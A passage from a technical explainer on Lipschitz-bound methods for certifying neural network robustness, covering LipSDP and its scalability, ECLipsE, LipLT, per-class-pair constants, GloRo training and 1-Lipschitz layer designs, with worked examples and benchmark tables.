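L²‖Δx‖² − (v · Δh)² ≥ 2 · sum over k of t_k Δh_k (w_k · Δx − Δh_k)

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network never produces. For the combinations it does produce, the right-hand side is at least 0. The margin then changes by at most L‖Δx‖, which proves that L is an upper bound.

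Both sides are quadratic, so the condition concerns the eigenvalues of a single matrix. Let W be the matrix with rows w_k and T the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The condition holds exactly when

M = [ −L²I, WᵀT ; TW, −2T + vvᵀ ]

has no positive eigenvalue, where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The entries of M are linear in L² and in the multipliers. Minimising L² is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint is that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues (here, the matrix −M), and a solver can find its global minimum.

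*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that the program always has a solution. With one hidden layer, its bound is never looser than the norm product, because setting every multiplier to ‖v‖² proves the bound ‖v‖ · ‖W‖.

### Solving it by hand

In the example network, W has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin of class 1 over class 2 has v = (1, 1, −1). Call the changes in the two inputs a and b, and the changes in the three hidden outputs p, q and r. With T = 2I and L² = 2, the left-hand side of the condition minus the right-hand side is

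2(a² + b²) − (p + q − r)² − 4[p(a − p) + q(−a − q) + r(b − r)]

= 2(a − p + q)² + 2(b − r)² + (p + q + r)².

A sum of squares is never negative, so √2 is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is also the exact value, so no other multipliers can give a smaller bound. The certified radius at (3, 1) is 1.41, compared with 0.82 from the norm product, or 0.89 after rescaling the third unit.

The improvement comes from the first two units, which together compute |x₁|. Their inequalities place p between 0 and a, and q between 0 and −a, so the changes p and q cannot have the same sign, and |p + q| is at most |a|. The norm product, by contrast, allows both changes to move the margin in the same direction.

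For the margin over class 3, multipliers of 1, 1 and 0 prove a bound of 1, which is also exact. Each pairwise margin needs a separate semidefinite program.

### What the relaxation still loses

LipSDP accounts for the range of each unit's slope but not for which slopes can occur together. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but LipSDP returns 2, the same as the interval calculation and SeqLip. Any combination of slopes between 0 and 1 satisfies LipSDP's inequalities, so for one hidden layer its bound can never be smaller than the exact maximum that SeqLip searches for. Its advantage over SeqLip is that a solver can compute a proved bound without trying every on-off pattern.

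Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that LipSDP can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of a sorting unit. MaxMin takes two numbers and outputs the larger and then the smaller. Its constant is 1, but LipSDP gives √2 when MaxMin is written with ReLUs. One ReLU receives x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, so exactly one is active unless the numbers are equal. LipSDP's slope inequalities treat each ReLU separately, so they don't rule out both being active. Both outputs would then follow x₁, and a change in x₁ would produce an output change √2 times as large. The paper replaces the separate inequalities with inequalities for the whole pair, which express that sorting never enlarges a distance and preserves the sum.

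Biases also drop out of the calculation, because it uses only differences. For Kuang and colleagues' ten ramps, LipSDP gives a bound of 10, half the norm product, even when the ramps follow one another and the true constant is 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues state that their LipSDP bounds almost coincide with the true constants of networks trained on MNIST. They compare the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they take to be a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU networks, however, this norm can exceed the true constant. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), it is 2, twice the true constant. LipSDP cannot return a bound below this norm, because a slope of 1 for every unit satisfies all the program's inequalities. The close agreement therefore shows that the bounds were near the lowest LipSDP could return, not that they were near the true constants. Jordan and Dimakis's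 comparison is a better test. LipSDP's bound was well above the exact constant on both datasets, although the exact constants were computed only over limited regions of the input space.

### An error in the original version

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer and LipSDP-Neuron has one per unit, as above. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate, also has a multiplier for every pair of units. It assumes that, since all units apply the same function, the slope inequality must also hold for the difference between two units:

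(Δh_i − Δh_j) · ((Δz_i − Δz_j) − (Δh_i − Δh_j)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1, so the left-hand side is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

A similar inequality holds for the values of two units at a single input, because both values lie on the same curve. It fails for changes in those values because the two units start from different points on that curve. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) compares multipliers for pairs of values with multipliers designed for ReLUs. It uses a semidefinite program to find local upper bounds and check whether they are exact.

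The error can make a certificate worthless. Pauli, Koch and colleagues built a network that computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, whose steepest slope is about 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive L as a Lipschitz bound for this network, so the certified radius could be arbitrarily large. The two hidden units have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The false inequality implies that their outputs do too, which would make the network's output constant.

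The correction restricts T to diagonal matrices, with one multiplier per unit and none for pairs of units. The other two versions already gave valid bounds.

### Why size is a problem

The matrix M has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues measured how the matrix's size affects running time on networks with one hidden layer.

| Hidden units | One multiplier per unit | One multiplier per layer |
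|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1,500 | 82 s | 59 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Doubling the number of units from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the computing time by nine. Using a single multiplier instead of 3,000 reduced the time by only about a third, so most of it comes from the size of the matrix rather than the number of unknowns.

If the time keeps growing with the cube of the number of units, a single convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 56-by-56 grid (200,704 units) would take about seven years. Its matrix would take up about 320 gigabytes in double precision.

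### Cutting the network into pieces

A simple remedy is to split a deep network into short sub-networks, run LipSDP on each, in parallel if desired, and multiply the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues used this method to bound a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each. It took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per unit and under 4 minutes with one per layer.

Each cut brings back the assumption behind the norm product, that the worst-case input change for one piece produces the worst-case input change for the next. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) show that when every layer has its own program, each program returns that layer's spectral norm, so the product is the ordinary norm-product bound.

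The loss of tightness from splitting can be moderate if the pieces are long. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares splitting into 10-layer pieces with GLipSDP, a 2024 method that gave the same bounds as unsplit LipSDP on all 20 smaller test networks. With 60 units per layer, splitting made the bound 2.2 times larger at 30 layers (1.29 against 0.58) and 8.8 times larger at 70 layers (1,760 against 201). GLipSDP's running time grows slowly with depth but fast with width, and at 80 units per layer it exceeded the one-hour limit.

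Another remedy keeps the bound unchanged. In a deep network, each slope inequality links a unit only to the layer just before it, so the large matrix has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. A matrix with this pattern, a case of chordal sparsity, has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that have none, each covering neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single large constraint with these smaller ones. This saves the most time in deep networks. It helps less when the layers are wide, because each small matrix still has to cover at least two whole layers.

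### Replacing the solver with gradient steps

Standard solvers for semidefinite programs work with the whole matrix at every step. LipDiff, published in 2024, instead turns the constraint into a penalty on the matrix's largest eigenvalue and reduces that penalty by gradient steps, using the automatic differentiation in deep-learning software. This uses much less memory, but the result may be far from the optimum when the steps stop.

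In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*'s tests, LipDiff's bounds were often barely better than the norm product. On a network with 25 layers of 40 units, LipDiff's bound was 24,095, compared with 24,404 for the norm product and 2.1 for LipSDP. On most of the larger networks, its bounds were above the norm product, even though it ran on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the other methods ran on a laptop. These tests come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and different settings might have given LipDiff better results.

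### One layer at a time

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones. It eliminates one layer after another from the matrix inequality, much as one solves a system of equations by eliminating variables. Write Λ_i for the multipliers of layer i, which are the earlier ones times 2/L². Starting from M₀ = I, each step computes

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

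If all these matrices have only positive eigenvalues, L² is the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ, where W_N is the last weight matrix. For given multipliers, this gives the same result as the large matrix. But LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together, whereas ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers without taking into account any weight matrix beyond the next one, so its running time grows linearly with depth.

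A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver because it uses a single number for each layer, λ = 2/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ. In the example network, s is 2 and λ is 1. For the margin over class 2, this gives L² = 10/3, or L ≈ 1.83. The resulting radius at (3, 1) is 1.10, between the norm product's 0.82 and the exact 1.41. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calls the formula optimal among single numbers, but in this network λ = 1.9 gives a tighter bound on L, 1.43.

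The table compares the methods on two of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*'s random networks, each with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. For the larger network, LipSDP ran on 10-layer pieces using three parallel processes.

| Method | 25 layers of 60: bound | Time | 70 layers of 120: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 106,596 | – | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
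| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 30.6 | 186 s | 678,056 | 412 s |
| LipDiff | 94,251 | 145 s | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 9,192 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.56 s |

On the smaller network, ECLipsE took about a tenth of LipSDP's time and gave a bound about four times larger. ECLipsE-Fast is hard to improve on when computing time is short. In about half a second, it gave a bound for the larger network that was 26 million times smaller than the norm product. That bound, 31 million, would still be too large to certify anything.

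### Adding information about the input region

All these bounds are global. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* follows the same recursion but narrows each unit's slope range to the slopes possible in a ball around one network input. Before processing a layer, it computes each unit's input at the centre of the ball, then bounds how far that value can move by multiplying the radius by a Lipschitz bound for the unit, which the recursion has already produced. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball and slope 0 if its input stays negative. Narrower slope ranges can never worsen the best bound from the full matrix inequality.

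If every unit in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is affine, and the algorithm merges it with the next one into a single matrix. This can change the bound suddenly. The following bounds are for a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs, whose slope is 0.01 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The network's norm product is 3.1 × 10¹⁰, and its gradient norm at the centre of the ball is 0.0015.

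| Radius of the ball | One multiplier per unit | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 | 18,110,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 11,970,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.0015 | 600,800 |

When the radius shrank from 1/5 to 1/25, the bound fell by a factor of more than nine million. At the smallest radius it equals the gradient norm at the centre to four digits, so it is essentially exact. The closed formula does not tighten in the same way, because it resets the lower end of each slope range to 0 and so treats units known to be active as undecided.

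Using local information does not always make up for the accuracy lost by choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. On a network with 15 layers of 60 ReLUs, the most accurate local variant gave a Lipschitz bound of 28.3 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP gave a bound of 16.2 for the whole input space.

Results on random networks with dozens of layers also overstate the practical gain. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a gradient penalty, the local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times larger than the norm product did. On Kuang and colleagues' three-layer MNIST network, ECLipsE's bound was only a third below the norm product. Networks this shallow have fewer layers at which the norm product can lose accuracy.

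### Polynomial optimisation

LiPopt, which Latorre and colleagues published in 2020, treats the slopes as unknowns. If the input moves in direction d, the output of a network with one hidden layer changes at the rate

sum over k of v_k s_k (w_k · d),

where s_k is the slope of unit k. This is a polynomial in the slopes and the entries of d. Its maximum over all slopes between 0 and 1 and all directions of length at most 1 is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. LiPopt relaxes the maximisation to a convex problem, which can be a semidefinite program, and uses the fact that few of the variables appear together. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* lists it among the methods for the max norm and for smooth activations.

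Multiplying LipSDP's bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives a valid bound for the max norm, but for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, this makes the bound 28 times larger. In 2022, Wang and colleagues derived a semidefinite program that bounds the max-norm constant directly.

### Using the inequality in training

One could also train a network while constraining LipSDP's bound to stay small. But the matrix contains products of multipliers and weights, so the constraint is not convex if both can vary. Pauli, Koch and colleagues fix the multipliers, which makes a rearranged form of the inequality linear in the weights. Their training alternates between ordinary gradient steps and a semidefinite program that moves a copy of the weights back within the bound. Fixing the multipliers loosens the bound, and every round requires running a solver.

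ul Abdeen and colleagues change variables so that weights and multipliers can vary together. They name the semidefinite step as the bottleneck, because its cost grows with the cube of the number of activations. For larger networks, including ones for ImageNet, they check layer-wise constraints only on random low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix can satisfy such a condition on a subspace and violate it elsewhere, so passing the check does not by itself prove a bound. Layers built to satisfy the matrix inequality for any choice of their parameters need no solver at all.

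### How far the methods reach

The 70-layer network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*'s tests has about 8,300 hidden units and about a million weights, and the more accurate variants took between 6 and 24 minutes. This is close to the largest network that researchers handled in 2025 without splitting the network into pieces. The single 64-channel convolutional layer above has 24 times as many units, and a ResNet for ImageNet contains several layers of that size. Fazlyab and colleagues suggested unrolling convolutions into ordinary weight matrices, but those matrices are too large for the solvers.

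LipSDP does not apply to transformers such as Swin-L. It requires every non-linear part to be a function of limited slope, and attention does not meet this requirement because it multiplies inputs by one another.

The same trade-off persists in control engineering, even though networks there are often small. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that full semidefinite certificates for a controlled system typically grow with the total number of neurons. They process most of the network with a layer-by-layer recursion, so the final matrix condition depends only on the widths of the last two layers.

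*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP remain much less scalable than the norm product. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the norm product takes under a second to compute but gives a bound that is far too large, and nobody can yet solve the semidefinite program for a network of that size.

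## What does a large number of classes add to the cost?

A certificate has to cover every rival class. It can use either one constant L for the whole logit vector, with the factor √2, or a separate constant for each pair of classes.

K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own Lipschitz constant. That is 45 constants for 10 classes, 19,900 for 200 and 499,500 for 1,000. Certifying one input requires only the constants for pairs that include its predicted class, which is 9 for 10 classes and 999 for 1,000. Training is more demanding because the constants must be recomputed as the weights change at every step, and all the pairs may be needed if a single batch of images contains every class.

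A method that needs a separate run for each pair of classes soon becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. LipSDP took 20.6 seconds on Jordan and Dimakis's small digit networks. At that speed, the 499,500 runs needed for 1,000 classes would take about 119 days.

### Only the last layer differs

All pairs share every layer except the last. Let z be the output of the last hidden layer (the features) and w_i the row of the last weight matrix W that belongs to class i. Apart from a bias, the pairwise margin between classes i and j is (w_i − w_j) · z. If the layers before the last one have a joint Lipschitz constant of at most H, the pairwise constant is at most

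H · ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This is the row-difference variant that Tsuzuku and colleagues used in their own experiments. H is the expensive part, and it is the same for every pair. The distances all come from one matrix product, because WWᵀ contains every inner product w_i · w_j, and

‖w_i − w_j‖² = ‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖² − 2 w_i · w_j.

The ImageNet classifier in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) has 1,000 classes and 4,096 features. At that size, the product takes about 4.1 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

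The shortcut is exact for the last layer, because dividing (w_i − w_j) · z by ‖w_i − w_j‖ gives the distance from the feature vector z to the plane on which the two classes tie. It can lose accuracy only in the next step, which divides by H to convert this into a distance between inputs.

In the example network, the rows for classes 1 and 2 differ by (1, 1, −1), which gives the bound of √6 ≈ 2.45 and the distance of 0.82 at (3, 1) found earlier. For classes 1 and 3, the bound is √2 · √2 = 2 and the distance is 3/2 = 1.5. The certified radius is the smaller of the two distances, the 0.82 for class 2.

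Bounding each logit separately and adding the two bounds seems to take less computation, since it requires only K constants. By the triangle inequality, the sum H‖w_i‖ + H‖w_j‖ is never smaller than H‖w_i − w_j‖. In the example, the sum is 3.41, which gives a radius of 0.59, smaller than the radius from the whole vector.

### When each bound wins

If both bounds use the same H, the pairwise bound is never larger than the other, because w_i − w_j equals Wᵀ(e_i − e_j) and so has length at most √2‖W‖.

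The gain is large when the logits share a common term. In the earlier example network, adding 10x₁ to every logit changes the last layer's rows to (11, −9, 0), (10, −10, 1) and (10, −10, 0). The differences between the rows stay the same, so the pairwise radius at (3, 1) is still 0.82. The norm of the last layer rises to 24.5, so the radius from the whole-vector product falls from 0.71 to 0.04.

Using the actual distance between rows also tightens the bound for similar classes. Two rows of length 1 at an angle of 20° are only 0.35 apart, but the √2 formula uses 1.41, as it does for every pair, which is about four times too large. The predicted class and its strongest rival are often similar, and the margin between them is then small too, so this error would reduce an already small certified radius to about a quarter of its size.

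The whole-vector bound can give a larger radius than the pairwise bounds if there is enough compute to run a more accurate method once but not for every pair of classes. In the example network, SeqLip's whole-vector radius of 1.41 is well above the 0.82 from row differences, because SeqLip treats the two layers together.

### Normalised and orthonormal rows

Some networks restrict the last layer so that these distances are known in advance. If the rows are orthonormal, each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Every squared distance is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the factor is always √2. The last layer has norm 1, so the pairwise and whole-vector bounds are equal. Orthonormal rows require at least as many features as classes, and the rows have to be adjusted together.

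It is simpler to scale each row to length 1 without making the rows orthogonal. Hu and colleagues do this in their networks, following Singla and colleagues. The squared distance between two such rows at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the rows point in opposite directions. A certificate that assumed √2, the distance for orthogonal rows, would overstate the radius for an opposite pair by 41%.

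The whole-vector bound is a poor substitute for the actual distances between normalised rows. With 1,000 nearly parallel rows of length 1, the norm of the last layer is close to √1000 ≈ 31.6, so the whole-vector factor approaches 44.7, although a factor of 2 is enough for any pair.

### A tighter bound for each pair

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, a 2023 paper by Fazlyab and three co-authors, introduces a bound called LipLT that improves on the norm product without a semidefinite program. It splits each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder:

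max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear halves of neighbouring layers combine into one matrix, in which opposite effects can cancel. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound is

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This bound never exceeds the norm product, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖. Control engineers call the split a loop transformation, and it also works for other activations with a limited range of slopes.

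For the example's margin between classes 1 and 2, multiplying (1, 1, −1) by the first weight matrix gives (0, −1), which has length 1, because the first two hidden units cancel. The bound is ½ · 1 + ½ · √6 ≈ 1.72, and the radius rises to 1.16. For classes 1 and 3, the product is zero and the bound is 1, which is exact.

| Bound for classes 1 and 2 | Constant | Radius at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two logit bounds | 3.41 | 0.59 |
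| Whole vector, norm product | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise, last-layer differences | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Whole vector, LipLT | 2.12 | 0.94 |
| Pairwise, LipLT | 1.72 | 1.16 |
| Exact | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In a deeper ReLU network, one can cut the chain of weight matrices into blocks, multiply the matrices inside each block, and then multiply the norms of the blocks. LipLT averages the results over all ways of cutting the chain. With h hidden layers there are 2^h ways, and cutting everywhere gives the ordinary norm product. Combettes and Pesquet had derived the same formula in 2020. LipLT computes it with a recursion in which the number of norms grows only with the square of the depth, and processing them in parallel keeps the running time roughly proportional to depth.

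LipLT gives the correct constant, 1, for any number of stacked absolute values, because every block of two or more matrices multiplies to zero. It doesn't improve on the norm product or LipSDP for max(0, x) − max(0, −x), where all three return 2.

### Training with pairwise constants

Fazlyab's team built these constants into the training loss. For each correctly classified image, the loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty that falls as the certified radius grows and stops once the radius passes a chosen cut-off. On CIFAR-10, they used a cut-off of 0.2 for a test radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

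The certified radius is a minimum over rivals, so its gradient depends on only one rival at a time. The penalty therefore uses a smooth lower bound on the minimum:

−(1/t) · log( sum over rivals j of exp(−t · m_j / L_j) ).

The soft minimum is below the true minimum by at most log(K − 1)/t, where K is the number of classes. This bound grows with K unless t rises too. The experiments used t = 5 for 10 classes and t = 12 for 200, so the gap can reach 0.44 in both cases, three times the test radius. The gap affects only training, since the final certificate uses the true minimum.

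After training, the team averaged the LipLT constants over all pairs of classes.

| Constant | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 64.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Sum of two logit constants | 212.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| √2 times whole-vector constant | 419.8 | 23.4 | 60.4 |

On MNIST, the pairwise norm product averaged 266.1, about four times the pairwise LipLT constant. At a radius of 1.58, the norm product certified barely 1% of the test digits, while LipLT certified 63%. But the network was trained against LipLT, which favours LipLT. On a network trained against the norm product instead, the two bounds were almost equal.

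Training a separate CIFAR-10 network with each type of constant is a fairer test. These are the certified robust accuracies at 36/255.

| Constant used | LipLT | Norm product |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 64.2% | 54.7% |
| Whole vector | 63.2% | 53.8% |
| Sum of two logit constants | 56.5% | 50.3% |

Most of the gain comes from LipLT, which adds more than nine points in the first two rows. Using a constant for each pair of classes instead of one for the whole output vector adds only about one point, so for 10 classes a single constant is nearly as good once the network has adapted to it.

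The results against other training methods are mixed. On MNIST, the paper compares its 63.4% with 50.1% for a GloRo network, a competing design that the next part describes. That network used ReLUs, but GloRo had already reached 62.8% with sorting units. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new method certified 18.0% and GloRo 22.4%.

Fazlyab's team list very deep networks and large numbers of classes as a limitation, because the pairwise bounds then take a lot of computation during training. Their algorithm sends one vector for each pair of classes backwards through all the layers. They considered this too slow for Tiny-ImageNet's 19,900 pairs, so they applied LipLT only up to the last hidden layer and used row differences for the rest.

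They also suggest computing constants only for pairs of classes that both appear in the current batch. A batch with 128 of the 200 labels would then need 8,128 constants. But this omits competing classes that have no image in the batch, and one of those can determine the radius. Including them raises the count to 17,344, only 13% fewer than for all pairs.

Because each backward pass is linear, one could save more computation by sending back one vector per class instead of one per pair (200 instead of 19,900). A matrix product would then give the distances between these vectors at every layer, as it does for the last layer.

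### How GloRo keeps the extra cost small

GloRo, short for "globally robust", is a training method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proposed in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The simplest version adds the constants of two logits, and a tighter variant uses the constant K_ij of each pairwise margin. Hu and colleagues compute K_ij from the norm product of the earlier layers and the distance between the last layer's rows. The network keeps its prediction i only if

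f_i(x) > f_j(x) + ε K_ij

for every rival j, and otherwise outputs an extra class that means "not certified".

Each training step runs a few rounds of power iteration per layer and computes the row distances. Leino and colleagues measured 6.9 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 1.8 seconds for ordinary training. Memory per image rose from 2.5 to 3.6 megabytes. After training, they run the power iteration to convergence once and store the constants. Certifying an input then takes one evaluation of the network and K − 1 comparisons.

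Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images took 0.4 seconds. A method with local Lipschitz bounds took 5.8 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took over ten hours.

The approach also works with 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, although that involves about 50 million comparisons between a predicted class and a rival. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) builds on GloRo's pairwise constants in a certifier that takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor.

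Adding classes reduces accuracy more than it increases computing time. Hu and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes and certified them at a radius of 1. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network by 10%, but reduced both the accuracy and the certified accuracy of the GloRo networks by 30%. They attribute the larger drop to the gap of 2ε that certifying a radius ε requires between the regions of any two classes, because more classes make it harder to keep all those gaps away from real images.

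## How do networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers avoid the computation?

A network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz is itself 1-Lipschitz, because the constant of a composition never exceeds the product of the layers' constants. The designer therefore has a valid bound, L = 1, before training starts. Certifying an input takes one forward pass and one division:

radius = margin / √2.

The true constant of such a network may be well below 1 and too hard to compute. The radius is then smaller than it could be. The value 1 is a convention, because scaling all the logits leaves the radii unchanged.

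Imposing the constraint after training does not improve the certified radius. Dividing each layer of a ReLU network by its norm, and rescaling the biases to match, divides every margin by the norm product, so the radius is the same as the one obtained from the norm product. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, say that in practice the network loses output range and cannot fit its data. The constraint has to hold during training, so that the optimiser adjusts the weights to separate the classes while satisfying it.

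### The example network with a bound of 1

The ReLU version of the example network has a norm product of 2 because it needs two units to compute |x₁|. A single absolute-value unit can compute it instead. In the absolute-value version, the first weight matrix is the identity, the activations are the absolute value for x₁ and a ReLU for x₂, and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both matrices have norm 1 and neither activation can increase the difference between two inputs, so the product is 1.

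The three logits are still |x₁|, max(0, x₂) and 0, so this is the same function written differently. At (3, 1) the certified radius is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is exact, while the norm product of the ReLU version gives 0.71. Finding the exact radius required no search or semidefinite program.

### Where to impose the constraint

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint enters through the loss, the weights or the optimiser.

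Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the loss. For each weight matrix W they add the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are orthonormal. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal. It preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1.

With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which is one step of an orthogonalisation algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. It changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But during training, gradient steps on the classification loss keep pushing the singular values away from 1, so the network is only approximately 1-Lipschitz. If each layer of a 30-layer network had a norm of 1.02,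 the product of the norms would be 1.81, and a radius that assumed a constant of 1 could be 81% too large.

A parameterisation enforces the constraint exactly by computing the weights from free parameters with a formula whose result always satisfies it. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the parameters by differentiating through the formula. The formula has to run at every training step, but for most methods the final weights can be computed once after training and stored. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) uses Björck and Bowie's algorithm in this way, with two or three iterations per forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end.

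The remaining option is to change the optimiser so that the weights never leave the set of orthogonal matrices. If W is orthogonal and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, one update with step size α is

A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), then W ← W · exp(−αA).

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential is orthogonal, because exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. In two dimensions the exponential is a rotation, so each training step turns W by a small angle.

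### Four constructions and why they work

Spectral normalisation, orthogonal weights, almost-orthogonal rescaling and some residual layers all satisfy one matrix condition, as Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. Then, for every vector x,

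‖W T^(−1/2) x‖² = xᵀ T^(−1/2) WᵀW T^(−1/2) x ≤ xᵀx,

so W T^(−1/2) is a 1-Lipschitz map. Searching for the best T would mean solving a semidefinite program for each layer. Any valid T gives the guarantee, though, and each construction supplies one by a formula.

Spectral normalisation sets T = ‖W‖²I, which divides W by its spectral norm and so gives it norm 1. For the first weight matrix of the original example network, this changes the singular values from √2 and 1 to 1 and 0.71. The second direction shrinks by 29%, although its singular value was already within the limit of 1. If ten layers in a row each shrank a signal by 29%, only 3% of it would be left, but the certificate would still divide the margin by √2. The method also has to estimate the norm at every training step, usually by power iteration.

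The Cayley transform keeps all the singular values at 1. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start from any square matrix B of free parameters, form the skew-symmetric matrix A = B − Bᵀ, and use the weights

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary and those of I + A therefore cannot be zero. Transposing Q reverses the sign of A, which gives

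QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A can change places. So Q is orthogonal and ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖.

In two dimensions, A has off-diagonal entries a and −a, and Q is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. Setting a = 1 gives a quarter turn, but no finite a gives a half turn. In general, the formula cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, which rules out even the matrix that swaps two coordinates. Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and minus ones can produce such matrices, but gradient descent cannot optimize the signs. Trockman and Kolter saw no improvement from choosing them at random.

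For a layer with more outputs than inputs, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) lists an extended version of the Cayley transform. It splits the parameters into a square block U and a remainder V, sets A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV, and stacks (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) on top of −2V(I + A)⁻¹. The columns of the stacked matrix are again orthonormal, which can be checked by multiplying out.

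Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers, the subject of Prach and Lampert's paper, need no inverse and no iteration. They divide column i of W by the square root of

T_ii = sum over j of |(WᵀW)_ij|.

To check the condition, write M = WᵀW and take any vector u. Since 2|u_i||u_j| ≤ u_i² + u_j²,

uᵀMu ≤ sum over i, j of |M_ij| · ½(u_i² + u_j²) = sum over i of T_ii u_i²,

so T − M has no negative eigenvalue. If the columns of W are already at right angles, M is diagonal and the rescaling makes every singular value exactly 1. This is the case for the example network's first matrix, where WᵀW has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. AOL divides the first column by √2 and leaves the second alone, so nothing is lost.

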